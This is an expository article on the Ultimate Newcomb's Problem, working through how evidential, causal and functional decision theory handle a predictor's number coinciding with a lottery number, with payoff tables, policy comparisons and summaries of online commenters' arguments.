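# The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem: evidential decision theory when two numbers coincide

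## The problem and the decision theories it tests

The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed it in a short post of the same name on the discussion site LessWrong in September 2013. A very good predictor has picked one number and a random lottery has picked another, and the two are the same. The agent cannot tell whether the shared number is prime or composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), and she would much rather it were composite. Her choice cannot affect the lottery, but it is evidence about the predictor's number, which in this case is also the lottery's number. The puzzle is whether she should let that evidence guide her.

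### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the original puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor whose past forecasts were, say, 99.9% correct has already forecast her choice. It put the million in box B if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

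| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why each side finds its own answer obvious. Nearly everyone who one-boxed in the past left with $1,000,000 and nearly everyone who two-boxed left with $1,000, so two-boxing looks foolish. But the agent gets whatever is in box B either way, and her choice only determines whether she also gets the $1,000. A friend who could see into box B and wanted her to be rich would advise two-boxing whether the box was full or empty. Two-boxers will say that the one-boxers got rich because they were given a full box, not because they one-boxed, just as people in business class aren't wealthy because they fly business class.

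Evidential decision theory (EDT) makes the one-boxer's reasoning precise. The agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act and on everything she has observed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define the expected utility of an act a under EDT in essentially this way:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) × U(o)

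The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the value of an outcome, here simply the money, and x stands for everything the agent has observed. In Newcomb's problem x does no work, since she sees nothing that bears on the contents of box B. It will do a great deal of work later, when x includes the fact that two numbers are equal. (The agent also has to give each act some probability of happening. If she is already certain that she will one-box, "the probability of a full box given that I two-box" has no defined value.)

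With a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time, the sums come out as follows:

One-boxing: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $0 = $999,000

Two-boxing: 0.001 × $1,001,000 + 0.999 × $1,000 = $2,000

So an EDT agent one-boxes, and it isn't close.

Causal decision theory (CDT) makes the two-boxer's reasoning precise. The agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot cause. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the contrast compactly: both theories favour the act with the best distribution over outcomes, and CDT adds that the agent must hold fixed the things outside her control. One standard way to write this is to list the states of the world s that the act cannot influence, and to weight each by its probability without conditioning on the act:

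EU(a) = Σ P(s | x) × U(a, s)

In Newcomb's problem the states are "box B is full" and "box B is empty". If q is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The predictor's accuracy can affect q but not the $1,000 difference. An agent who knows how good the predictor is and expects to two-box should set q at about 0.001, which makes one-boxing worth about $1,000 and two-boxing about $2,000. If she expects to one-box, she should set q at about 0.999, and the values are about $999,000 and $1,000,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both cases, so the CDT agent two-boxes.

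How good does the predictor need to be before an EDT agent one-boxes? Let a1 be the probability that the prediction was right given that the agent one-boxes, and a2 the probability that it was right given that she two-boxes. Box B is full if the predictor was right about a one-boxer or wrong about a two-boxer, which gives:

One-boxing: a1 × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − a2) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher value exactly when a1 + a2 is greater than 1.001. If the two accuracies are equal, each needs to be above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance.

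The inequality also implies that a single accuracy figure doesn't settle what an EDT agent does. Suppose a predictor forecasts one-boxing every time, and 999 in 1,000 players one-box. This predictor is right 99.9% of the time. But a1 is 1 and a2 is 0, so their sum is 1, and an EDT agent who knows this will two-box, since the million is there whatever she does. The $999,000 and $2,000 above are correct only if the predictor is 99.9% accurate about one-boxers and about two-boxers separately. Most statements of Newcomb's problem take this for granted. The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem will require the same assumption, which is a little easier to overlook there.

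### Functional decision theory, and what a policy is

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because they are computing the same sum. A good predictor's model of the agent's reasoning is like a second calculator. So when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and box B is probably empty, whereas if she imagines one-boxing, box B is probably full. She therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $999,000 for one-boxing and $2,000 for two-boxing, and also one-boxes.

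She reaches that choice by different reasoning, though, and the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem relies on this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two calculators' outputs "subjunctive dependence" and distinguish it from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, picking a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, she lets the predictor's forecast vary with her choice but holds the Tokyo calculator's colour fixed. An EDT agent doesn't make this distinction. She includes all the evidence her act provides when calculating expected utility, whatever the source of the correlation.

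The usual argument for preferring FDT's treatment uses the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. In the standard version, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke, since abstaining wouldn't affect the lesion. FDT therefore agrees with CDT here, although it agrees with EDT about the predictor. FDT is less rigorous, however. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure's output, and they call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Newcomb-style puzzles mostly don't require such a method because their descriptions specify who is predicting whom.

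A policy is a rule that says what to do for each thing the agent might observe. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box B there is only one thing to observe, so choosing a policy and choosing an act come to the same. In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem the agent sees either that the two numbers match or that they don't, and with two possible acts for each observation there are four policies:

- one-box whether or not the numbers match
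- two-box whether or not they match
- one-box unless they match
- two-box unless they match

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that in their preferred version of FDT the agent compares policies rather than single acts, though this makes no difference to the problems in their paper. A policy includes responses to observations the agent may never make. Even when the numbers don't match, an agent can have a settled answer about what she would do if they did, and a predictor who understands her well enough will know it.

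### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

Yudkowsky keeps the transparent box A, which holds $1,000, but box B now contains a visible number, 1033, instead of money. The predictor, Omega, puts a prime number in box B if it predicts one-boxing and a composite number if it predicts two-boxing, and its predictions have been right in 99.9% of cases. The Bank of Omega pays the agent $1 million if the number in box B is prime and nothing if it is composite. So far this is Newcomb's problem, except that the bank pays the $1 million based on the number in box B, instead of Omega putting the money in the box.

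A screen next to the boxes shows the number that a separate lottery has drawn at random. The lottery pays $2 million if its number is composite and nothing if it is prime. The agent plays both games, and the lottery's terms are the same whichever boxes she takes. Today the number on the screen is also 1033.

Several further conditions close off ways of explaining this away:

- The agent has played a few thousand times before, and this is the first time the numbers have matched. She therefore has no reason to suspect that anyone rigged the match. Play often enough and a coincidence will turn up.
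- Omega knew the lottery's number when it made its prediction, and it is also right in 99.9% of the cases where the numbers match. The agent can't dismiss the match as a freak case in which Omega's record no longer counts. To use this figure in EDT's formula one has to read it as applying to one-boxers and two-boxers separately, as in Newcomb's problem.
- Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's. Yudkowsky adds this in brackets, and commenters soon asked whether it can be true together with the condition before it.
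- The agent has two minutes and no calculator, and if she tries to factor the number, a runaway trolley will run her over. (Yudkowsky borrowed the trolley from a parody of a different thought experiment.)

The ban on factoring is a joke, but it also keeps the agent uncertain whether 1033 is prime, which the puzzle requires. The number is prime, and a patient person can show this by ruling out possible divisors. One commenter noted that 1033 is 1050 minus 17, which rules out 2, 3, 5, 7 and 17 at once, and then eliminated the remaining candidates. An agent who had done this would learn nothing about the number from her own choice, and she would be in something close to the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. The particular number is unimportant as long as she doesn't know whether it is prime.

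When the numbers differ, the two games pay out separately. Both banks may pay, or neither, so the agent's total can range from nothing to $3,001,000. When the numbers match, exactly one bank pays, because the shared number is either prime or composite but not both.

| When the numbers match | 1033 is composite | 1033 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | $2,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-boxing | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

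As in the table for Newcomb's problem, two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000 in each column, so a CDT agent has the same reason to take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, however, two-boxing is evidence that the agent is in the worse column, where box B is empty. Here it is evidence that Omega picked a composite number, and when the numbers match, the composite column is better by a million dollars. The EDT agent, who gave up $1,000 in the original problem for evidence of being in the better column, can now get both that evidence and the $1,000 by two-boxing.

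### Two numbers, one predictor

Omega's number depends on what Omega expects the agent to do, while the lottery's number comes from a random draw that would have gone the same way had she been a different sort of person. The two numbers are equal today, but that doesn't make the lottery's number depend on her. A commenter on *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, a follow-up post of 10 September 2013, wrote that the agent controls the probability that Omega's number is composite but not the probability that the lottery's number is.

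*Newcomb's Lottery Problem* (Heighn, 2022) describes a variant in which this separation fails. The two numbers differ, and the lottery pays only if both are prime. Omega's number therefore helps determine whether the lottery pays, so a prediction about the agent can win or lose her the lottery money. In Yudkowsky's lottery, the only connection between the prize and Omega's prediction is that the two numbers happen to be the same.

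*Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, a post from October 2021, reproduces Soares's restatement of the problem from an email exchange. The restatement makes the separation clearer by giving the lottery an operator, Omicron, who picks a number at random each day and pays $2 million if it is composite. Omega works as before, and today Omicron happens to have picked the number in the box. Soares also drops the trolley, the earlier games and the accuracy figures, and replaces 1033 with an unnamed number X whose primality the agent is unsure of. These changes make the puzzle cleaner but leave out some detail about how a match comes about.

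Soares introduces the problem as a rare case where EDT and CDT agree with each other and disagree with FDT. In Newcomb's problem and in the smoking lesion, the two older theories disagree and FDT agrees with one of them. Someone could therefore argue that FDT adds nothing, since a person could get the same answers by switching between EDT and CDT. That argument fails here because both older theories favour two-boxing. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post, wedrifid, first took the puzzle for the transparent-box problem with redundant words added, but came to appreciate it for this reason. In the discussion of Soares's restatement, one commenter pointed out that the theories also divide this way in a transparent-box problem with a small chance of misprediction.

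The title and the trolley can make the problem look like a parody, and some readers took it for one. One commenter, writing from a workshop at Yudkowsky's institute, said flatly that it wasn't, and people have seriously disagreed about the answer.

EDT recommends taking both boxes because doing so is strong evidence that the shared number is composite and the lottery has paid. CDT also recommends two-boxing, since it brings in an extra $1,000 whatever the number is. FDT recommends taking only box B, because the agent's decision procedure determines what kind of number Omega picks but does not affect her chance of winning the lottery. Others, including a commenter on Soares's restatement, object that the match is itself part of the outcome, and that an EDT agent should not condition on it without being told how Omega decides whether the numbers will be equal.

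## The case for taking both boxes

Before choosing, the agent sees that the two numbers match. An evidentialist, someone who accepts EDT, treats the match as part of what she knows. She therefore counts two-boxing as evidence that both Omega's number and the lottery's are composite, and she takes both boxes because that would be better news than taking one.

### The expected values after a match

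Suppose that among people who see matching numbers, Omega is right about 99.9% of one-boxers and 99.9% of two-boxers. If Omega predicts correctly, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $2,001,000. If Omega is wrong, a one-boxer gets $2,000,000, because the number is composite, and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

One-boxing: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000

Two-boxing: 0.999 × $2,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000,000

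EDT favours two-boxing by $999,000. To see how much this depends on Omega's accuracy, let a1 and a2 again be the probabilities of a correct prediction given one-boxing and given two-boxing, but now also conditional on the numbers matching.

One-boxing: a1 × $1,000,000 + (1 − a1) × $2,000,000 = $2,000,000 − a1 × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: a2 × $2,001,000 + (1 − a2) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 + a2 × $1,000,000

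Two-boxing has the higher value exactly when a1 + a2 is greater than 0.999. If the two accuracies are equal, each needs to be above 49.95%, so an EDT agent would take both boxes even if Omega were slightly less accurate than a coin toss.

In Newcomb's problem the sum had to exceed 1.001 before she would one-box. The two thresholds lie on either side of 1 because of what happens to the $1,000. The quantity a1 + a2 − 1 measures how strong the evidence from her act is. In Newcomb's problem it is the amount by which one-boxing, compared with two-boxing, raises the probability of a full box. After a match it is the amount by which two-boxing raises the probability of a composite number. Either way the good news is worth that amount times $1 million. But in Newcomb's problem she has to give up $1,000 to get the good news, so it must be worth more than $1,000 to her. After a match the good news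 and the $1,000 both come with two-boxing. She would two-box even if her choice told her nothing at all about the number. (Whether the accuracies after a match really do add up to more than 0.999 depends on how matches come about.)

An EDT agent takes both boxes when the numbers match because the lottery's prize is larger than Omega's. Usually the numbers differ, and her choice is almost no evidence about the lottery's number. She then wants Omega's number to be prime, because that gets her $1 million, so she one-boxes, as she would in Newcomb's problem. When the numbers match, a prime number still gets her Omega's $1 million but rules out the lottery's $2 million. A composite number is now better by $1 million, and two-boxing is evidence that the number is composite.

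### Why the evidentialist won't ignore the match

All of this relies on the agent using the match when she works out how likely the number is to be composite. Evidentialists justify using it by the principle of total evidence, the principle that a rational agent should base her probabilities on all the relevant evidence she has. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap helped introduce it in 1950. Gerhard Schurz writes it as P(H) = P(H | E), where P(H) is the probability she should actually give to a hypothesis H and E is her total evidence.

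The principle matters because part of someone's evidence can support a conclusion that the whole does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evidence* (2006) gives the example of a man who introduces himself as Fritz. His word is normally a good reason to believe that this is his name, but not if you learn that he is a pathological liar. Similarly, if the agent facing the boxes considers only that the lottery drew its number at random, her choice is no evidence about that number. But she also knows that the same number is in box B, and that Omega put it there after predicting her choice.

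She seems unable to reject the evidentialist's figure without giving up part of the problem's description. Supposing that she two-boxes, she is 99.9% sure that the number in box B is composite, and she can see that the screen shows the same number. She can't coherently be 99.9% sure that 1033 is composite when she looks at the box and only 50% sure when she looks at the screen. To reject the figure for the lottery, she would also have to reject it for the box, which would contradict Yudkowsky's stipulation that Omega is just as accurate when the numbers match.

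The lottery's randomness is a reason for the agent to have no particular expectation before the draw, but not a reason to disregard the match afterwards. A gambler who has seen the ball land on red doesn't go on treating red and black as equally likely because the wheel is fair. So the evidentialist thinks that anyone who wants the agent to set the match aside must give a reason for doing so.

There is also a practical argument for using all of one's evidence. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. A bettor may know that a horse will have the champion jockey, and know many other things about the race besides. The horse has one probability of winning relative to the jockey alone and another relative to everything the bettor knows. Both can be correct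 statements of what that evidence supports, so why bet on the second? The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short theorem. If an observation costs nothing, making it before choosing is never worse in expectation than choosing without it:

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

The sums run over the possible results E of the observation, and each maximum is over the available acts A. On the left, the agent learns the result and then takes the best act for it. On the right, she picks one act in advance and keeps to it whatever the result. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent can always take the act she would have picked in advance. Good extended the theorem to evidence the agent already has by treating it as a record she can consult for free. As Graves (1989) describes the result, she cannot raise her expected utility by ignoring information she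 already has.

An evidentialist can't rely heavily on this theorem, however. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that it assumes the observation doesn't affect anything on which the success of her acts depends. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows that for an EDT agent the theorem can fail even when the observation has no such effect. In his example, the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside box B before choosing, and the predictor took her response to this offer into account. Whatever she saw, she would then take both boxes. Agreeing to look is therefore strong evidence that box B is empty, so according to EDT she should refuse. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent pays £100,000, and according to EDT she should pay.

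So an EDT agent sometimes prefers not to know, but once she has looked, she can't choose as if she hadn't. If she has seen that box B is empty, one-boxing can't be evidence that it is full, so under EDT she should take the $1,000. In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, she has already read the lottery's screen when the problem begins. She may wish she hadn't, since agents who two-box on a match can lose money over many games, but wishing doesn't change what the match and her choice together indicate about the number.

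The principle of total evidence, though, is about what to believe. It supports the evidentialist's probability of 99.9%, but it doesn't show that she should base her choice on it. Someone could accept that probability and still reject her decision, as a few of the people who first discussed the problem eventually did.

### The two-boxers of 2013

In the thread under *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, several commenters settled on two-boxing before they read anyone else's answer. One of them calculated the expected values above, $2 million against $1,001,000. Another explained that they didn't know whether the number was prime, what Omega had predicted, or which type of agent they were. Their choice would be strong evidence about their type, and therefore about Omega's prediction, and so about the number. They wanted the number to be composite, so they took both boxes, expecting to become 99.9%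 confident that it was.

A commenter whom others addressed as Richard gave the longest defence. He argued that if he one-boxed, the number was prime and he would get $1 million, and that if he two-boxed, it was composite and the lottery would pay. When someone objected that the lottery had drawn its number at random, one commenter couldn't make sense of the objection and answered that there was one number, that it was either prime or composite, and that two-boxing had a 99.9% correlation with Omega having put a composite number in the box.

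Someone else told Richard that by the same logic he would refuse to chew gum in a puzzle much like the smoking lesion, where a gene causes both throat abscesses and an inclination to chew gum, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Richard answered that he would chew the gum. An agent who notices her inclination already has the evidence about the gene, and her decision to chew adds nothing to it. He thought that this reply didn't work in Yudkowsky's problem, because Omega bases its prediction on the reasoning that produces the decision, so no earlier clue makes the decision uninformative. This seems right to me as far as the evidence goes, and it explains how someone can two-box here without giving up gum or cigarettes in the other puzzles.

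Richard later admitted that he had neglected the cases in which the two numbers differ. After considering them, he still thought he should use all the available information, including the fact that the numbers were the same this time, though he said he was not at all certain.

One commenter argued that two-boxing follows from EDT only if the agent is playing for the last time. If she expects to play many more games, one-boxing today may also be evidence that she will one-box in later games, which would earn her more in the long run. The expected values above don't include future games.

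Several two-boxers changed their minds. One had asked how two-boxing could be a bad decision when 99.9% of two-boxers would have $2 million and 99.9% of one-boxers only $1 million. After a long exchange, this commenter conceded that a winning way of deciding can include a choice that loses on a particular occasion, and attributed the mistake to behaving as if EDT were correct. Another had estimated a probability of about 0.999 that the number was composite given two-boxing. In an edit, this commenter kept this estimate but said that the conclusion that one should two-box had been too hasty.

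A third commenter first defended two-boxing by arguing that a match is just like a credible offer of $2 million to two-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, which you would accept. Partway through the comment, the writer noticed that the lottery would have paid the $2 million anyway, and gave up the argument. The analogy breaks down because the person making the offer pays you for two-boxing and the lottery doesn't. But an evidentialist doesn't claim that the lottery pays her for two-boxing. Thinking about many games instead of the one in front of them led these commenters to doubt that the evidence was a reason to act.

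### Does EDT claim to control arithmetic?

Some two-boxers described their reasoning in ways that made it easy to ridicule. One two-boxed on the premise that a decision could influence whether the number was prime, and called that premise absurd-sounding. Another would have two-boxed on the "bizarre theory" that this could cause the number to be composite, but checked and found that 1033 is prime. A critic complained that a group of commenters apparently thought they could control arithmetic. Soares's wording in *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* doesn't help the evidentialist answer this complaint, because his EDT agent reasons that taking both boxes "makes X composite".

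EDT doesn't need any such premise. Its formula uses the probability that the number is composite given each act, not what the act causes. Suppose a teacher gives composite numbers to the pupils she expects to arrive late and primes to everyone else. A pupil who arrives late has good evidence that the number on his sheet is composite, but his lateness didn't make it composite. Omega's prediction likewise influenced which number went into the box, but no one influenced whether that number is composite.

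EDT requires the agent to give 1033 some probability of being composite, and how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts is a difficult question in its own right. If she two-boxes and later finds that the number is prime, Omega has made one of its rare errors, and she collects $1,001,000. Her evidence was misleading, but she wasn't trying to change a mathematical fact.

An EDT agent makes no stranger claim here than in Newcomb's problem, where she one-boxes because of what it indicates about box B, without supposing that she can change the past. Someone who one-boxes for that reason can hardly object that arithmetic is beyond her control. That leaves the general complaint, which Schwarz's textbook attributes to advocates of CDT, that rational choice aims to bring about good outcomes, not to receive good news. This complaint is serious, but it doesn't depend on the use of prime numbers.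 One of the critics in the 2013 thread even granted that two-boxing changes the evidence about whether the player has won the lottery, but objected that it never influences the lottery.

### The extra $1,000

A CDT agent also takes both boxes, but she doesn't ask what her choice indicates about the number. Let c be the probability, given the match, that the shared number is composite. She holds c fixed when she compares the two acts:

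One-boxing: c × $2,000,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000 + c × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: c × $2,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 + c × $1,000,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for any value of c. In Soares's account, the CDT agent takes both boxes because the extra $1,000 is all she can control, while the EDT agent considers that $1,000 inconsequential.

Two-boxing after a match therefore has an unusual amount of support. A friend who knew whether 1033 was prime would advise the agent to take both boxes in either case. An EDT agent rejects such a friend's advice in Newcomb's problem but follows it here. The usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers leave richer, also supports two-boxing here, because among agents who see a match, nearly all two-boxers leave with $2,001,000 and nearly all one-boxers with $1,000,000.

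But the theories agree only because of these particular payoffs, and they differ on how much worse one-boxing is. An agent who expects to two-box should set c at about 0.999, so one-boxing is worth $1,999,000 under CDT, $1,000 less than two-boxing. Under EDT it is worth $1,001,000, which is $999,000 less than two-boxing.

Changing the lottery's prize separates them. If the lottery pays L for a composite number, EDT's value for two-boxing minus its value for one-boxing is:

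$1,000 + (a1 + a2 − 1) × (L − $1,000,000)

With both accuracies at 99.9%, this is zero when L is about $998,998. Below that prize an EDT agent one-boxes.

| Lottery prize | EDT's value for one-boxing | EDT's value for two-boxing | EDT's choice | CDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $999,000 | $2,000 | One-box | Two-box |
| $500,000 | $999,500 | $501,500 | One-box | Two-box |
| $998,998 | about $999,999 | about $999,999 | Indifferent | Two-box |
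| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-box | Two-box |
| $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $2,000,000 | Two-box | Two-box |

With no lottery prize, the expected values are those of Newcomb's problem. If the prize is exactly $1,000,000, the agent has no reason to care whether the number is prime, and both theories favour two-boxing for the extra $1,000. With Yudkowsky's prize of $2,000,000, they both favour it, but for different reasons. CDT favours two-boxing whatever the prize, because changing the prize changes the expected value of both acts by the same amount.

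The theories also disagree if box A is changed so that taking both boxes loses the agent $1,000 instead of gaining her $1,000. A CDT agent would then one-box, but an EDT agent would still two-box after a match. With Yudkowsky's prize and 99.9% accuracy, she would keep two-boxing until the charge reached $998,000. To a causal decision theorist, this looks like paying a large sum for good news about a lottery number that has already been drawn.

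The two agents take both boxes when the numbers match. When the numbers don't match, the CDT agent still takes both, but the EDT agent takes only box B.

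## The case for taking only box B

An FDT agent takes only box B whether or not the numbers match. Over many games she wins the lottery exactly as often as a CDT or EDT agent. She also collects Omega's $1 million far more often than the CDT agent and at least as often as the EDT agent.

Several one-boxers who commented on *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* reached their answer by comparing policies instead of studying a single match between the numbers. One of them described this as treating humans as bots. For Omega's purposes, the agent is equivalent to her policy, and Omega makes the same prediction whether it simulates her or analyses how she thinks. One can then ask how much money each policy makes.

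An FDT agent always one-boxes, a CDT agent always two-boxes, and an EDT agent two-boxes only when the two numbers match.

### Prime days and composite days

Omega knows the lottery's number before it chooses its own, so it helps to take the days on which the lottery draws a prime number separately from the days on which it draws a composite one. Suppose for now that Omega is never wrong. (An error in one game in a thousand moves the averages below by about $1,000 at most.)

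When the lottery number is prime, the lottery pays nobody. The FDT agent will one-box, so Omega has to give her a prime number, which may or may not match the lottery's, and she gets $1,000,000. The CDT agent will two-box, so Omega has to give her a composite number, and she gets only the $1,000 in box A.

The EDT agent can't see matching numbers when the lottery's number is prime. If Omega put that number in box B, she would notice the match and take both boxes, so Omega's prediction that she would one-box would be wrong. A commenter on *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* thought that this made an accurate prediction impossible, because if Omega chose a composite number instead, the numbers would differ and she would one-box. But another commenter pointed out that Omega can give her a different prime. She then sees two different numbers, one-boxes, and gets $1,000,000.

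On a composite day the lottery pays each agent $2,000,000. The FDT agent still gets a prime number, which can't match, and leaves with $3,000,000. The CDT agent gets a composite number, which may match, and leaves with $2,001,000. The EDT agent's result depends on which number Omega uses. If it uses the lottery's number, she sees a match, two-boxes and leaves with $2,001,000. If it uses a prime, she sees no match, one-boxes and leaves with $3,000,000.

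| Policy | Prime day | Composite day |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box (FDT) | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Always two-box (CDT) | $1,000 | $2,001,000 |
| Two-box only on a match (EDT) | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000 with a match, $3,000,000 without |

A commenter in the 2013 thread worked through the one-boxing and match-dependent policies this way, calling them OneBoxBot and ConditionalBot. The FDT agent does at least as well as the other two on every draw of the lottery, not just on average.

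No policy can earn more than the FDT agent's, including rules that commenters tried out, such as two-boxing whenever the number ends in 3. If Omega is right, nobody can take the $1,000 from box A and also collect Omega's million, so the most anyone can get apart from the lottery is $1,000,000. The FDT agent gets that every day, and the lottery's prize is the same for everyone.

### Average earnings

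Let p be the probability that the lottery's number is composite. Let m be the probability that Omega makes the numbers match when a match is compatible with a correct prediction. Weighting the two kinds of day by their probabilities gives the average earnings per game:

FDT: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + p × $3,000,000 = $1,000,000 + $2,000,000p

CDT: (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $2,001,000 = $1,000 + $2,000,000p

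EDT: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + p × [m × $2,001,000 + (1 − m) × $3,000,000] = $1,000,000 + $2,000,000p − $999,000pm

The lottery contributes the term $2,000,000p, which is the same in all three. The EDT agent sees a match on a fraction pm of days. On each of those days she gains the $1,000 in box A but loses Omega's million, which leaves her $999,000 worse off than if she always one-boxed.

Soares assumes for clarity that Omega makes the numbers match whenever it can, so m is 1. A commenter in the 2013 thread had assumed a 10% chance of a match and a lottery that draws primes half the time. The commenter first leaned towards two-boxing but switched to one-boxing after doing the calculation.

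| Average per game, p = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box (FDT) | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Two-box only on a match (EDT) | $1,500,500 | $1,950,050 |
| Always two-box (CDT) | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

A truly random lottery would draw composites more often than this. Only 1,061 of the 9,000 four-digit numbers are prime, so p would be about 0.88. With m at 1, the EDT agent would then earn about $880,000 less per game than the FDT agent, instead of $499,500 less.

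In Yudkowsky's version, however, matches are very rare. If an EDT agent sees one match in 3,000 games, her policy costs her an average of $333 per game. That is easy to miss among winnings of $1 million to $3 million, but she still loses $999,000 in the game with the match.

That cost does not depend on the size of the lottery prize. If the lottery paid $100 million for a composite number, an EDT agent would prefer two-boxing on a match much more strongly, because two-boxing would be evidence that she had won $100 million. But she would win the lottery no more often than before, and each match would still leave her $999,000 worse off than an FDT agent on the same day.

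### Conditional and absolute probability

One commenter in the 2013 thread rejected the 10% example. The commenter argued that always one-boxing and two-boxing only on a match lead to different choices only when the numbers match. In that case, the EDT agent gets $2,001,000 and the FDT agent gets $1,000,000, so the commenter concluded that two-boxing on a match must be the better policy.

The argument compares the FDT agent's worst days with some of the EDT agent's best ones, because the two agents see matches on different days. The FDT agent's matches all fall on prime days, when the EDT agent sees no match and also earns $1,000,000. The EDT agent's matches all fall on composite days, when the FDT agent sees no match and earns $3,000,000.

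With p at 0.5 and m at 1, each agent sees a match on half of all days, but their earnings fall very differently.

| p = 0.5, m = 1 | Earnings on a match | Earnings without a match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box (FDT) | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Two-box only on a match (EDT) | $2,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,500 |

The EDT agent earns $1,001,000 more on a match and $2,000,000 less without one.

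Vladimir Nesov, who commented on *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem*, located the mistake in the kind of probability that the EDT agent relies on. Her choice changes the probability that the lottery's number is composite given that the numbers match. It doesn't change the absolute probability that the lottery's number is composite, which is what determines how often she wins the lottery. The two are connected by the usual rule for splitting a probability into cases:

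P(composite) = P(match) × P(composite | match) + P(no match) × P(composite | no match)

"Composite" refers here to the lottery's number. In the example above, the two agents get:

FDT: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

EDT: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

A player who switches from the FDT agent's policy to the EDT agent's raises the probability of a composite lottery number given a match from 0 to 1, but lowers the probability given no match from 1 to 0. The overall probability stays at 0.5. Another commenter in the 2013 thread made the same point without the algebra, saying that two-boxing on a match only makes the matches happen on days when the player was going to win the lottery anyway, and that she loses nearly a million dollars each time.

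Nesov's explanation also shows why the EDT agent's method usually works and why it fails in this problem. An agent's overall expected earnings are the average of what she can expect to earn in each situation, weighted by how probable that situation is. Normally her choice in a situation doesn't affect how probable the situation was, so making the best choice in each one also gives the best overall result. Here her choice does affect that probability, because Omega decides whether to produce a match partly by predicting what she would do if she saw one. The choice that earns the most once she sees a match therefore need not be the best overall.

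An agent who would two-box on a match therefore prevents Omega from matching a prime number, unless Omega makes an error. She almost never sees a matching prime, though she hasn't turned any primes into composites. Yudkowsky's 1033 is prime, so unless Omega made an error, only someone who one-boxes on a match would see that match.

A different explanation in the comments on the follow-up post is less reliable. It holds that one-boxers can earn more overall, despite earning less on each match, because they see matches much less often. If Omega uses the same m for both agents, the FDT agent sees a match on a fraction (1 − p)m of days and the EDT agent on a fraction pm. With a lottery over four-digit numbers those would be about 0.12m and 0.88m, so the claim is true of that lottery. But with p at 0.5 they see matches equally often, and the FDT agent still earns $499,500 more. What matters is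 which days the matches fall on. (Nesov recommends two-boxing in a variant where Omega runs the game only when the numbers match, since the choice then affects how often the agent gets to play with a composite number.)

### What an FDT agent imagines

The FDT agent can reach the same answer while looking at two identical numbers, without adding up earnings over many days. To do so, she needs a way to work out what else would be different if she chose differently.

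In Soares's account, the agent reasons that on days when the lottery will pay her, the number in the box and the lottery's number won't coincide. A reply in the comments explains that when she imagines a different choice, she should let Omega's number change and keep the lottery's number fixed, because only Omega's number depends on her choice.

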